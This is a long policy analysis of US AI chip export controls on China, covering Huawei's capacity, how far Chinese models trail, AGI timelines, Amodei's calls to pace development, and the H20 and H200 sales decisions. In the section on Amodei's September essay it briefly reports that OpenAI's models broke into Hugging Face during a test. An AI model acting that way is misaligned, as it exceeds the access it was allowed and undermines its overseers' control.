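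### Replacing American chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is still far behind Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Together these differences give Nvidia roughly 25 times as much new computing power as Huawei.

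Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Its chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits fewer transistors into the same area. Chinese versions of those machines will probably not be ready until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by making bigger chips and by linking 8,192 of them into one system, though chips that are far apart in the system exchange data more slowly. It also plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly start doing so in 2028.

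High-bandwidth memory is currently the tighter limit. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

These estimates support the second premise, though not in its most extreme form. Greg Allen of CSIS told TIME in January 2025 that a chipmaker needs five to ten years to turn even a huge investment into advanced production, and that the alternative to American chips was "no AI chips". That last claim is too strong, given Huawei's 1.5 million chips a year. The advantage is also temporary. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra described the task as controlling chipmaking technology for as long as China cannot make it domestically.

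### How far Chinese models trail

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, and by seven months on average. These figures seem to run to the end of 2025.

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones in 2026 vary widely. In the newest, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on 27 November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Ahmed named export controls as one cause, along with a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. An online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, concerned an evaluation published in May by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. One commenter noted that DeepSeek's model did worse on unpublished tests.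 The model might have been tuned to the public tests, or CAISI's own tests might have favoured American models.

Other analysts compare scores and find almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October.

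A model can score only slightly lower than another and still be many months behind. When good models get most of a test right, their scores bunch together even if one is much better at harder work. The estimated lag also depends on how analysts measure it. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through them all.

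Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. But gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months at a rate of 14 points a year, so the estimated lag depends on the measure used. A lag of between four and nine months fits most of the evidence. In a clip that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially", which is fair only if about half a year counts as substantial.

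### DeepSeek and the Huawei clusters

The lag alone does not show that chip controls caused it. Many people took DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, which left out research and earlier attempts. Amodei replied that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in the cost of training a model of the same ability.

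DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia H100s, H800s and H20s, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that the largest American developers had only two or three times as many chips. If he was right, DeepSeek had not yet experienced a severe shortage, so its success is weak evidence of how one would affect it. The controls had existed for two years by then, but Nvidia had legally sold many of the chips to China.

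Chinese companies have since tried to do without Nvidia. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible and whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model, released in April 2026, on Huawei chips. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can be used to train very large models, but China may still not have enough of them to keep up with the largest American projects.

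Data centres give a better idea of how much computing power China has. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's estimated chip sales. They estimated the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

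Horinger is now about as large as the world's biggest AI data centre was in August 2024. Epoch AI found that the size of the biggest has doubled every seven months since then. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). If each chip is half as fast as an H100, as Somala and Bye estimate for the Ascend 950, the site would match about 80,000 H100s and be no bigger than Horinger.

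CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* had warned that national totals of compute might not matter, because China needed only enough in one place for a single laboratory to match the Americans. It judged that China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 chips and might later reach several hundred thousand. Satellite images have not yet revealed a Chinese site close to the size of Colossus 2, but CSIS suggested that China might hide such sites among aluminium smelters or train one model across several data centres.

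Chinese data centres are thus about two years behind the largest American ones, but Chinese models are only about half a year behind. Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they imported, smuggled or rented abroad, and they learn from published research and from the answers of American models. They may also use their chips more efficiently. American models may not yet reflect the newest and largest American data centres. The third premise therefore holds only in part, because a large gap in compute has so far produced a much smaller gap in ability.

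### When a lead grows

AI already helps with AI research, so the fourth premise is true in a weak sense. Buchanan's example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that made one matrix multiplication routine 23 per cent faster. He called it the best evidence so far of recursive self-improvement. Google reported that this cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent, which is useful but far from a runaway process. Later systems can do much more of a researcher's work, so AlphaEvolve is a poor guide to how large the effect is now.

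Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the gap between leaders and followers could widen if AI systems become able to improve themselves rapidly. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading developer always has four times as many chips as its follower, and that more chips and better methods together multiply each developer's effective compute by ten every year. A fourfold increase then takes log₁₀(4), or about 0.6, of a year, so the leader stays about seven months ahead as long as both grow at this rate.

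Both developers then climb three more steps, under one of these assumptions:

- **AI does not affect the speed of research.** Every step takes each developer 12 months.
- **Research speeds up with a developer's own AI.** The steps take 12, 6 and 3 months, and the follower goes through them at the same pace as the leader did.
- **The help from AI also depends on the number of chips running it.** Human researchers supply one unit of research speed. The leader's AI adds nothing during the first step, one unit during the second and three during the third. The follower can run only a quarter as many copies, so its AI adds nothing, 0.25 and 0.75. The follower's steps take 12, 9.6 and 6.9 months.

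| Assumption | Lag after step 1 (months) | Lag after step 2 (months) | Lag after step 3 (months) | Leader's advantage on finishing step 3 (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not affect research | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Own AI speeds up research | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1.7 |
| AI's help depends on chips | 7 | 10.6 | 14.5 | 1.8 |

When research speed does not depend on AI, the leader's advantage stays the same in both time and capability. When each developer's own AI speeds up its research, the follower still reaches every level of capability seven months after the leader, but the capability gap widens because AI improves much more in seven months. The time lag grows only when a shortage of chips also slows the follower's research. Recursive self-improvement alone is therefore not enough to keep a rival from catching up later. The leader must also be able to turn its extra chips into faster research,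 by running more AI researchers or more experiments.

Copying can shrink the leader's advantage. Suppose AI does not affect research, but the follower needs only nine months for each step because it can learn from the leader's work. Its lag falls from seven months to four after the first step and to one after the second. Each step might also be harder than the last, which could cancel out the help from AI.

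The measured lag seems to have held steady or shrunk since 2023, rather than grown. This is only weak evidence against the fifth premise, because AI contributed little to AI research for much of that time. But it does show that a compute advantage did not compound by itself.

### What a lead would decide

The sixth premise has the least evidence behind it. According to CSIS, strategic planners believe that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". This is a prediction about a technology without a close precedent. The nearest precedent, nuclear weapons, offers little support for it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union.

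Buchanan compares AI to the tank. Britain and France invented it during the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it and overran much of Europe with it in the Second. He fears that American companies will build the best AI but other countries' armed forces will make better use of it. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him, added that a rival could attack data centres with drones or cut off their electricity.

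A self-improving system might differ from the tank if it could also work out how to use itself, design the weapons and run the factories. Amodei and Pottinger imagine something like this, "a country of geniuses contained in a data center". Someone would still have to build the factories, though, and China has a larger industrial base than the United States. Amodei thinks that base is why China could pull ahead if both countries had equally good AI.

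### Farrell's five bets

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, published the most direct criticism of this reasoning in January 2025 in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He was writing about the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and argued that its success depended on five separate bets:

- More compute keeps producing better AI, and only the most advanced chips will do.
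- AGI is close, and it will help to build still stronger AI.
- Export controls can actually keep the chips from China.
- BIS has the staff and information to run such a complicated system.
- The next administration will keep the policy.

If each of the five bets independently had a 70 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed about one time in six. The 70 per cent figure is invented, but it shows how a plan can be unlikely to work even when every part of it sounds reasonable.

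The political bet failed when the Trump administration withdrew the rule within four months. The bet on compute looks stronger than Farrell suspected after DeepSeek's results, because the best models have kept improving quickly as developers build larger data centres. He was right that physical goods are harder to track than money, which passes through a few central clearing systems. Smugglers still get chips into China, but far fewer than the millions that the largest projects need.

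Farrell was most sceptical about AGI. He cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that industry leaders predict AI progress poorly and have commercial reasons to exaggerate it. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, written in the summer of 2025, he guessed that the whole policy depended most on belief in a self-improving system. The controls cost American companies sales and encourage China to develop its own chips. Those drawbacks would be trivial if the United States gained a machine that kept improving itself and everything else, but they are much harder to justify without one.

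He also noted that Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had changed his mind. Earlier in 2025, Schmidt had expected AI at the level of top scientists by the end of the decade. By August, he and Selina Xu were writing that the date was uncertain and that the country was neglecting the AI it already had.

Farrell's guess about motives does not fit Sullivan well. Farrell named him among the believers in this view, but Sullivan said that same summer that he struggled with the idea of recursive self-improvement. Buchanan also defended the controls without relying on that idea. Sullivan and Buchanan may have played down their expectations afterwards, but the reason they gave for the controls does not depend on a lead compounding.

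One argument for restricting chip exports is that even a temporary lead in AI is useful. If American models stay seven months ahead, American intelligence agencies can use each new ability first, and companies have time to fix software flaws. Farrell quoted an unnamed official who put the lead at six to eighteen months and said that "every minute counts". Farrell partly agreed, conceding that if a huge technological change really was close, the United States would only have to stay ahead for long enough, not get everything right.

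A lead that does not compound is worth less, though, and to maintain it the government has to keep accepting lost sales and constantly enforce the controls. Such a lead is also worth little to an agency that takes longer than seven months to adopt a new model. Sullivan admitted that the United States was "behind the curve" in using AI for national security. Buchanan thought a country that built a lead but failed to use it would deserve "zero points".

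## How the case depends on when AGI arrives

A lead of a few months matters most if AGI arrives while the lead lasts. The date also matters because chip controls can have opposite effects in the short and long run. They cut China off from American chips at once, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, who can spend the money on better designs and bigger factories. If AGI arrives in 2028, the loss of imports will probably matter more than the growth of domestic chipmakers, but by 2040 China might have more computing power than it would have had with free access to American chips.

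There is some evidence for both effects. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in written testimony that China is trying to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. Those efforts began before the controls. China's government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the later spending the controls caused.

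### How long each control takes to work

A developer needs perhaps six to twelve months to buy and install chips, and another six to eighteen to develop and train a model on them. A ban on chip sales therefore starts to affect new models after roughly one to two years. It affects inference on existing models sooner, because a company can run them on new chips as soon as it installs the chips.

Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to affect AI developers, because a manufacturer has to install the tools, perfect the process and produce the chips before any developer can use them. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and took more than four years to start volume production there. In 2019 the first Trump administration got the Netherlands to block sales to China of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. By about 2023 the lack of these machines was clearly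 holding back SMIC, Huawei's chip manufacturer. CSIS thinks Chinese manufacturers might now be at or near the level of the world's best if they had them.

On the same schedule, a new control on chipmaking tools at the end of 2026 would begin to limit Chinese chip production around 2030, and Chinese models a year or two after that. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip design software probably take longer to work than chip controls but less time than tool controls.

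If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, withholding chips could still affect China's position, but new controls on chipmaking tools would come too late. If AGI arrives in the mid-2030s, controls on tools would matter more. Chips that China bought in 2026 would be obsolete by then, but a lack of tools in 2030 would still limit what its factories could make.

### When the two paths cross

Controls could eventually leave China with more computing power, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Chinese factories initially supply 1 unit of new computing power a year. With controls, China imports nothing, but its chipmakers have the whole market to themselves and double their output every year. Without controls, China imports 3 units every year, and its chipmakers, which must compete with Nvidia, multiply their output by only 1.6 each year. After t years, the annual supply is 2^t with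 controls and 3 + 1.6^t without them.

| Years from the start | Annual supply with controls | Annual supply without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 13.5 |

China's supply under controls overtakes its supply without them after about 2.7 years. But chips last for several years, so a developer in the third year is still using those from the first two. The total computing power China has acquired since the start takes longer to catch up under controls, about 4.3 years. Controls would therefore leave China with less computing power if AGI arrived within about four years, and with more if it arrived later.

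Fairly small changes to the assumptions move the crossing point a long way. Each row below changes only what it mentions:

| Assumption | Years until annual supply is higher with controls |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2.7 |
| Controlled supply grows 1.8 times a year | 3.7 |
| Controlled supply grows 1.7 times a year | 4.7 |
| Controlled supply grows 1.6 times a year, as it would without controls | Never |
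| Imports grow 1.3 times a year | 3.8 |
| Imports grow 1.6 times a year | 6.2 |
| Imports grow 1.6 times a year, controlled supply 1.8 times | 11.8 |
| Imports double every year | Never |

The original calculation holds imports fixed while Chinese production grows, which favours critics of the controls. Nvidia's data-centre chips have become about 1.6 times as fast each year. If that continued and China bought the same number of the newest chips every year, the computing power it imported would grow at the same rate, and the crossing point would move from under three years to more than six.

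The result also depends heavily on how much the controls speed up Chinese production. Nobody can observe China both with and without them, but the effect is probably small for now. Huawei's output is limited mainly by scarce memory and by machines that its suppliers cannot buy, so it could not make many more chips even with extra customers. Over a decade, though, revenue from those customers might pay for research that removes those limits. The model therefore supports only the conclusion that controls could backfire if AGI is far enough away. Nobody knows whether that means four years or twelve, or whether the paths would cross at all.

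### The Brookings argument for loosening

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) defends President Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200, and its case depends on when superintelligence will arrive. It accepts that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were just a few years away and only the best American chips could produce it, because the United States would then build it first and gain a permanent advantage. If superintelligence is not close, the commentary argues, strict controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place.

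The framing came from a January article in *Foreign Affairs* by Jake Sullivan, who had called the H200 decision "nuts", and Tal Feldman. They wrote that much depended on whether AI would accelerate toward superintelligence "or plateau for an extended period". They set out eight possible futures and wanted much tighter controls if superintelligence was achievable.

The Brookings commentary described a plateau in AI progress, judging that scaling seemed to have "hit a wall" and that tests showed only modest gains. Leading models had become so alike that some industry analysts called them commodities. The commentary also cited GLM-5, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu had built entirely with Chinese chips, as evidence that the controls were not achieving much.

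This argument rests on two claims, either of which could be right without the other. The first is that the United States should loosen the controls if superintelligence is not imminent. The second is that superintelligence is not imminent, because progress has stalled.

### What happened to the plateau

By the end of the year, the premise no longer held. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes successfully half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase every year. At that rate, the horizon would have become five to six times as long in the nine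 months after the Brookings commentary.

Results on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 changed even faster. The test puts a model in unfamiliar environments. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to it, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified that run. The model scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup, but either score rules out a plateau on this test.

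AI also seems to be speeding up AI research by much more than the 1 per cent saving in training time that Google reported for AlphaEvolve. In a study of Anthropic, METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI had probably caused most of the increase but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

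The doubling time has held up well to outside checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, that could bias the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

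It is less clear how far these gains extend beyond the checkable tasks on which developers train reasoning models. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not be general. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

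Performance in real jobs lags further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

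Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend METR's curve until it reaches AGI. But they don't support the idea of a plateau, because they still show growth in everyday work, though it is slower. The evidence doesn't settle whether AGI is two years away or ten, because AI research requires both a lot of checkable code and judgment about which experiments to run.

The claim that the United States should loosen controls if AGI is far off could be true even if AGI is near, but the Brookings commentary doesn't support it well enough. Loosening controls on a long timeline makes sense only if they speed up Chinese chipmaking considerably, or if the lost sales cost the United States more than the delay to China is worth. The commentary does not estimate either. It reports that the United States limits H200 exports to half the amount sold to American customers, so Chinese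 imports could grow with American demand. That growth would delay any point at which controls backfire. Officials also want to slow Chinese hacking and weapons research, which would be a reason for controls even if AGI were impossible.

A government that loosens controls also has to notice in time if it has misjudged when AGI will arrive. The view that AI progress had stalled was badly out of date within nine months, but a new ban on chip sales takes one to two years to affect Chinese models.

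### Too late or too early

Sceptics argue that the controls will not work whether AGI is near or far away. If it is near, they say, the controls come too late, because companies have already decided where to build the factories and data centres that will matter. If it is far away, chips will end up with whoever can earn the most from them, and governments will have to work ever harder to stop the trade. Sceptics add that countries will then benefit mainly from using AI well, whoever makes the chips. They compare this to oil, which brought more lasting wealth to countries that built industries with it than to many of those that pumped it.

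The first half of this dilemma applies to factories and chipmaking tools but much less to finished chips. If AGI arrives in 2029, denying China chips in 2027 could still limit the models it trains in 2028. The sceptics' argument is weakest if AGI arrives between about 2028 and 2035, when chip controls will have had time to work and China will probably not have caught up in chipmaking.

The second half assumes that controls must be nearly watertight. Sanctions on Russian oil were widely evaded, but through 2024 and 2025 Russia still had to sell its oil for about $15 to $20 a barrel less than the international benchmark. Chips should be easier to control than oil, because TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines. But a few companies once controlled the oil market too, and they lost that control over the following decades.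 China is spending heavily to bring about a similar change in chips. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, expected China to spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined.

Making AI and using it are harder to separate than the sceptics suppose. A Chinese company that wants to use AI on a large scale increasingly needs chips in China, because American developers already block customers there and the November 2026 rule restricts large rentals of foreign chips. Without those limits, it could in theory get most of the benefit by renting foreign chips or paying for American models. Even if two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times the computing power could run about ten times as many AI workers.

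The dilemma is therefore a good argument against expecting new factories or tool controls to matter for AGI in 2028, and against relying on chip controls if AGI comes after 2035, but a poor one against withholding chips in the years between. Some sceptics add that if AGI really is close, the main danger is losing control of it, and that a fight over chips will make it harder for the United States and China to prevent this together. Dario Amodei is concerned about the same danger but wants to keep the chip controls.

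### Controls as a condition for slowing down

Most arguments for the controls assume that the United States should reach AGI as fast as it can. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that controls could let the United States develop AI more slowly. He thought there was a strong chance that within a few years AI would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Developers need time to make such systems safe, he argued, but if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. Denying those countries chips and chipmaking tools would hold them back for a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

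The argument depends on a short timeline in two ways. There is little reason to slow down now unless the danger is near, and the buffer exists only while China lacks chips of its own. Amodei does not think controls can delay China by more than a few years, because after that "they will build their own chips". He would still refuse to sell even if powerful AI were much further away. He believes that China is determined to build a chip industry whether or not it can buy from Nvidia, so sales would only give it "a big boost" in the meantime. In the model above, Chinese production would then grow at the same rate with or without controls, so the effect of the controls could fade but not reverse.

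In June he still described the controls as one of several policies that "preserve optionality", meaning they leave governments room to act later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expected powerful AI if scaling laws held for another year or two, and called for tighter controls on chips and tools.

In January, Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had been drastically speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. He thought that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that in the same essay he urged the US government to keep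 advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China, and to do more to stop smuggling and the use of data centres abroad.

A slowdown of that length would use up more than the present American lead, which most estimates put at four to nine months. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months if the government closes the loopholes in the controls and stops Chinese developers from copying American models. A one-year slowdown would use up between half and all of that lead. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. But the plan requires controls that work much better than they have so far.

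Anthropic's commitments are far smaller. On 30 November it promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving later ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, it also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days absurdly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the number he uses for illustration, the waits would total only 84 days. The United States' current lead is large enough to allow delays of this size. Slowing down would require tighter chip controls only if it lasted about a year, and the proposed legal wait, repeated for each generation, could approach that.

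Controls also would not force anyone to use the buffer for safety. A government that wants the largest possible lead could keep the controls and ignore the request to slow down. President Trump responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also portrayed the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, according to Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026).

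Export controls may also make it harder to get China's cooperation, which Amodei accepts a worldwide slowdown would need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still wanted to seek it "while also holding the line on export controls". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei was asking for China's help while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

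So far, cooperation between the United States and China on AI seems to consist of a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up in September and Amodei welcomed. Each government can use a hotline without revealing how fast it is developing AI. But to agree on a shared limit on the pace of development, China would probably have to let outsiders inspect its data centres while the United States was still trying to keep those data centres short of chips.

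## The official case for selling chips to China

Officials who favour selling chips to China and those who wrote the export controls both want the United States to lead in AI. They disagree about what Chinese companies will do if they cannot buy from Nvidia. Defenders of the controls expect those companies to fall behind, while supporters of sales expect them to turn to Huawei, giving it the money to improve its chips and compete with Nvidia worldwide. The Trump administration adopted the case for sales in July 2025 and used it that December to justify selling a much faster chip.

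### The dependence argument

The argument starts with CUDA, the large collection of software tools that developers use to program Nvidia's chips and that Nvidia has built up since 2007. Huawei's chips use a different system, CANN, so a company that switches has to adapt and retest its programs. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, says in *Back to the Future* that CUDA is still far easier to use and maintain.

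Huawei needs customers to pay for better chips and to find the faults in its software. A Chinese company that stays with Nvidia does neither. If enough companies stay, Huawei's system remains awkward to use, and others have even less reason to switch. Keeping China reliant on American chips also lets the United States threaten to cut off the supply in a later crisis, which it could not do if China made its own.

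Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC on 15 July 2025 that he wanted to sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", while keeping one step ahead of what Chinese companies could build (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He ranked the chip on offer, Nvidia's H20, as "fourth best".

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" the same day and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He argued that the sales could "deprive Huawei" of growth (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*). Earlier he had made the market-share argument mainly about other countries. He warned that strict rules for the rest of the world could leave Huawei "everywhere", but said that the leading American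 chips "should not go to China", Tom's Hardware reported.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, never made that exception. If the United States stayed out of China, he said, "Huawei has got China covered, and Huawei has got everybody else covered." In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was more careful. He wrote that the country is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else.

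Supporters of chip sales can also back strict controls on chipmaking tools, because both policies slow Chinese chipmakers. The International Center for Law and Economics notes that some sceptics of chip controls want this combination. This position is more coherent than opposing all export controls, and Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to take it.

The weak point of this argument is that Huawei cannot make many more chips at present, so it can probably sell everything it produces. An Nvidia chip sold to China in 2026 therefore mostly adds to Chinese computing power and takes little business from Huawei. That could change once Huawei can make more chips than its customers want, which is also when the controls might start to backfire.

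Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's, and David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a former Trump administration official, thought the gap could widen to a factor of 17 by 2027. That makes it unlikely that Huawei would quickly replace Nvidia in China. But supporters of sales can reply that the United States is far enough ahead to sell its older chips safely.

### The H20 reversal

The government had stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, citing the risk that Chinese companies would build supercomputers with it. Huang met President Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

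Officials gave two explanations for the reversal that were hard to reconcile. One was the dependence argument. The other came from Lutnick, who suggested that the United States had lifted the ban in exchange for rare-earth magnets, which China had been withholding from foreign manufacturers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate shortly before that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". According to Rhodium Group, officials also claimed for the first time that they had always intended the ban as a bargaining chip.

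The timing makes it plausible that officials imposed the ban to trade it away. The government sent Nvidia its letter on 9 April, the day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent and shortly after China restricted exports of seven rare earths. If that was their aim, their stated worry about supercomputers was not the real reason for the ban, and Chinese pressure explains its end better than any theory about Huawei does.

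In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. The payment gave the government a financial interest in approving licences. It did not reduce the security risk, because the chips are equally useful to a Chinese laboratory regardless of who receives the money.

In a letter to Lutnick, some of Trump's former officials and other security experts called the reversal "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge in AI, Phenomenal World reported.

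Rhodium Group pointed out a problem with the policy. If the United States allows sales of better chips whenever Huawei improves, China's government can get both better Chinese chips and better American ones by supporting Huawei. After the previous three years, Chinese companies also had good reason to prepare for another ban. Huawei was reportedly working on software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its chips. It had used the same approach with phones, where its operating system ran Android apps until Huawei had enough apps of its own.

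The H20 soon became much less useful for keeping customers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's Ascend 950 calculates about three times as fast. Officials who wanted to stay one step ahead of Huawei would have had to allow sales of a faster chip.

### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. In the post, copied by TrumpDailyPosts (2025) in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*, he promised that the policy would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers". He also complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. His main justification was economic and did not mention Huawei.

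The decision to allow H200 sales to China did not cover Nvidia's two newer generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia said that selling the H200 to customers vetted by the Commerce Department struck "a thoughtful balance", according to DW. Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts". If, as Ben Buchanan holds, a lead in computing power gives the United States more time, each H200 sold to China reduces that time.

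The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule in January 2026 and gave American leadership in AI as its reason. The text contains nothing about Huawei or about keeping Chinese developers dependent, although officials had built their public case on both. BIS explained the purpose of only some of the conditions, but the concern behind each is fairly clear:

| Condition | Concern |
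|---|---|
| The chip is below the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth and was already on sale in the United States | China obtaining the best American chips |
| Exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them | Shortages for American developers |
| China receives at most half as much computing power as American customers, counted separately for each product | China matching American computing capacity |
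| No military, weapons or blacklisted users | Military use |
| The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter lists remote users from China, Russia and six other places | Forbidden users renting the chips |
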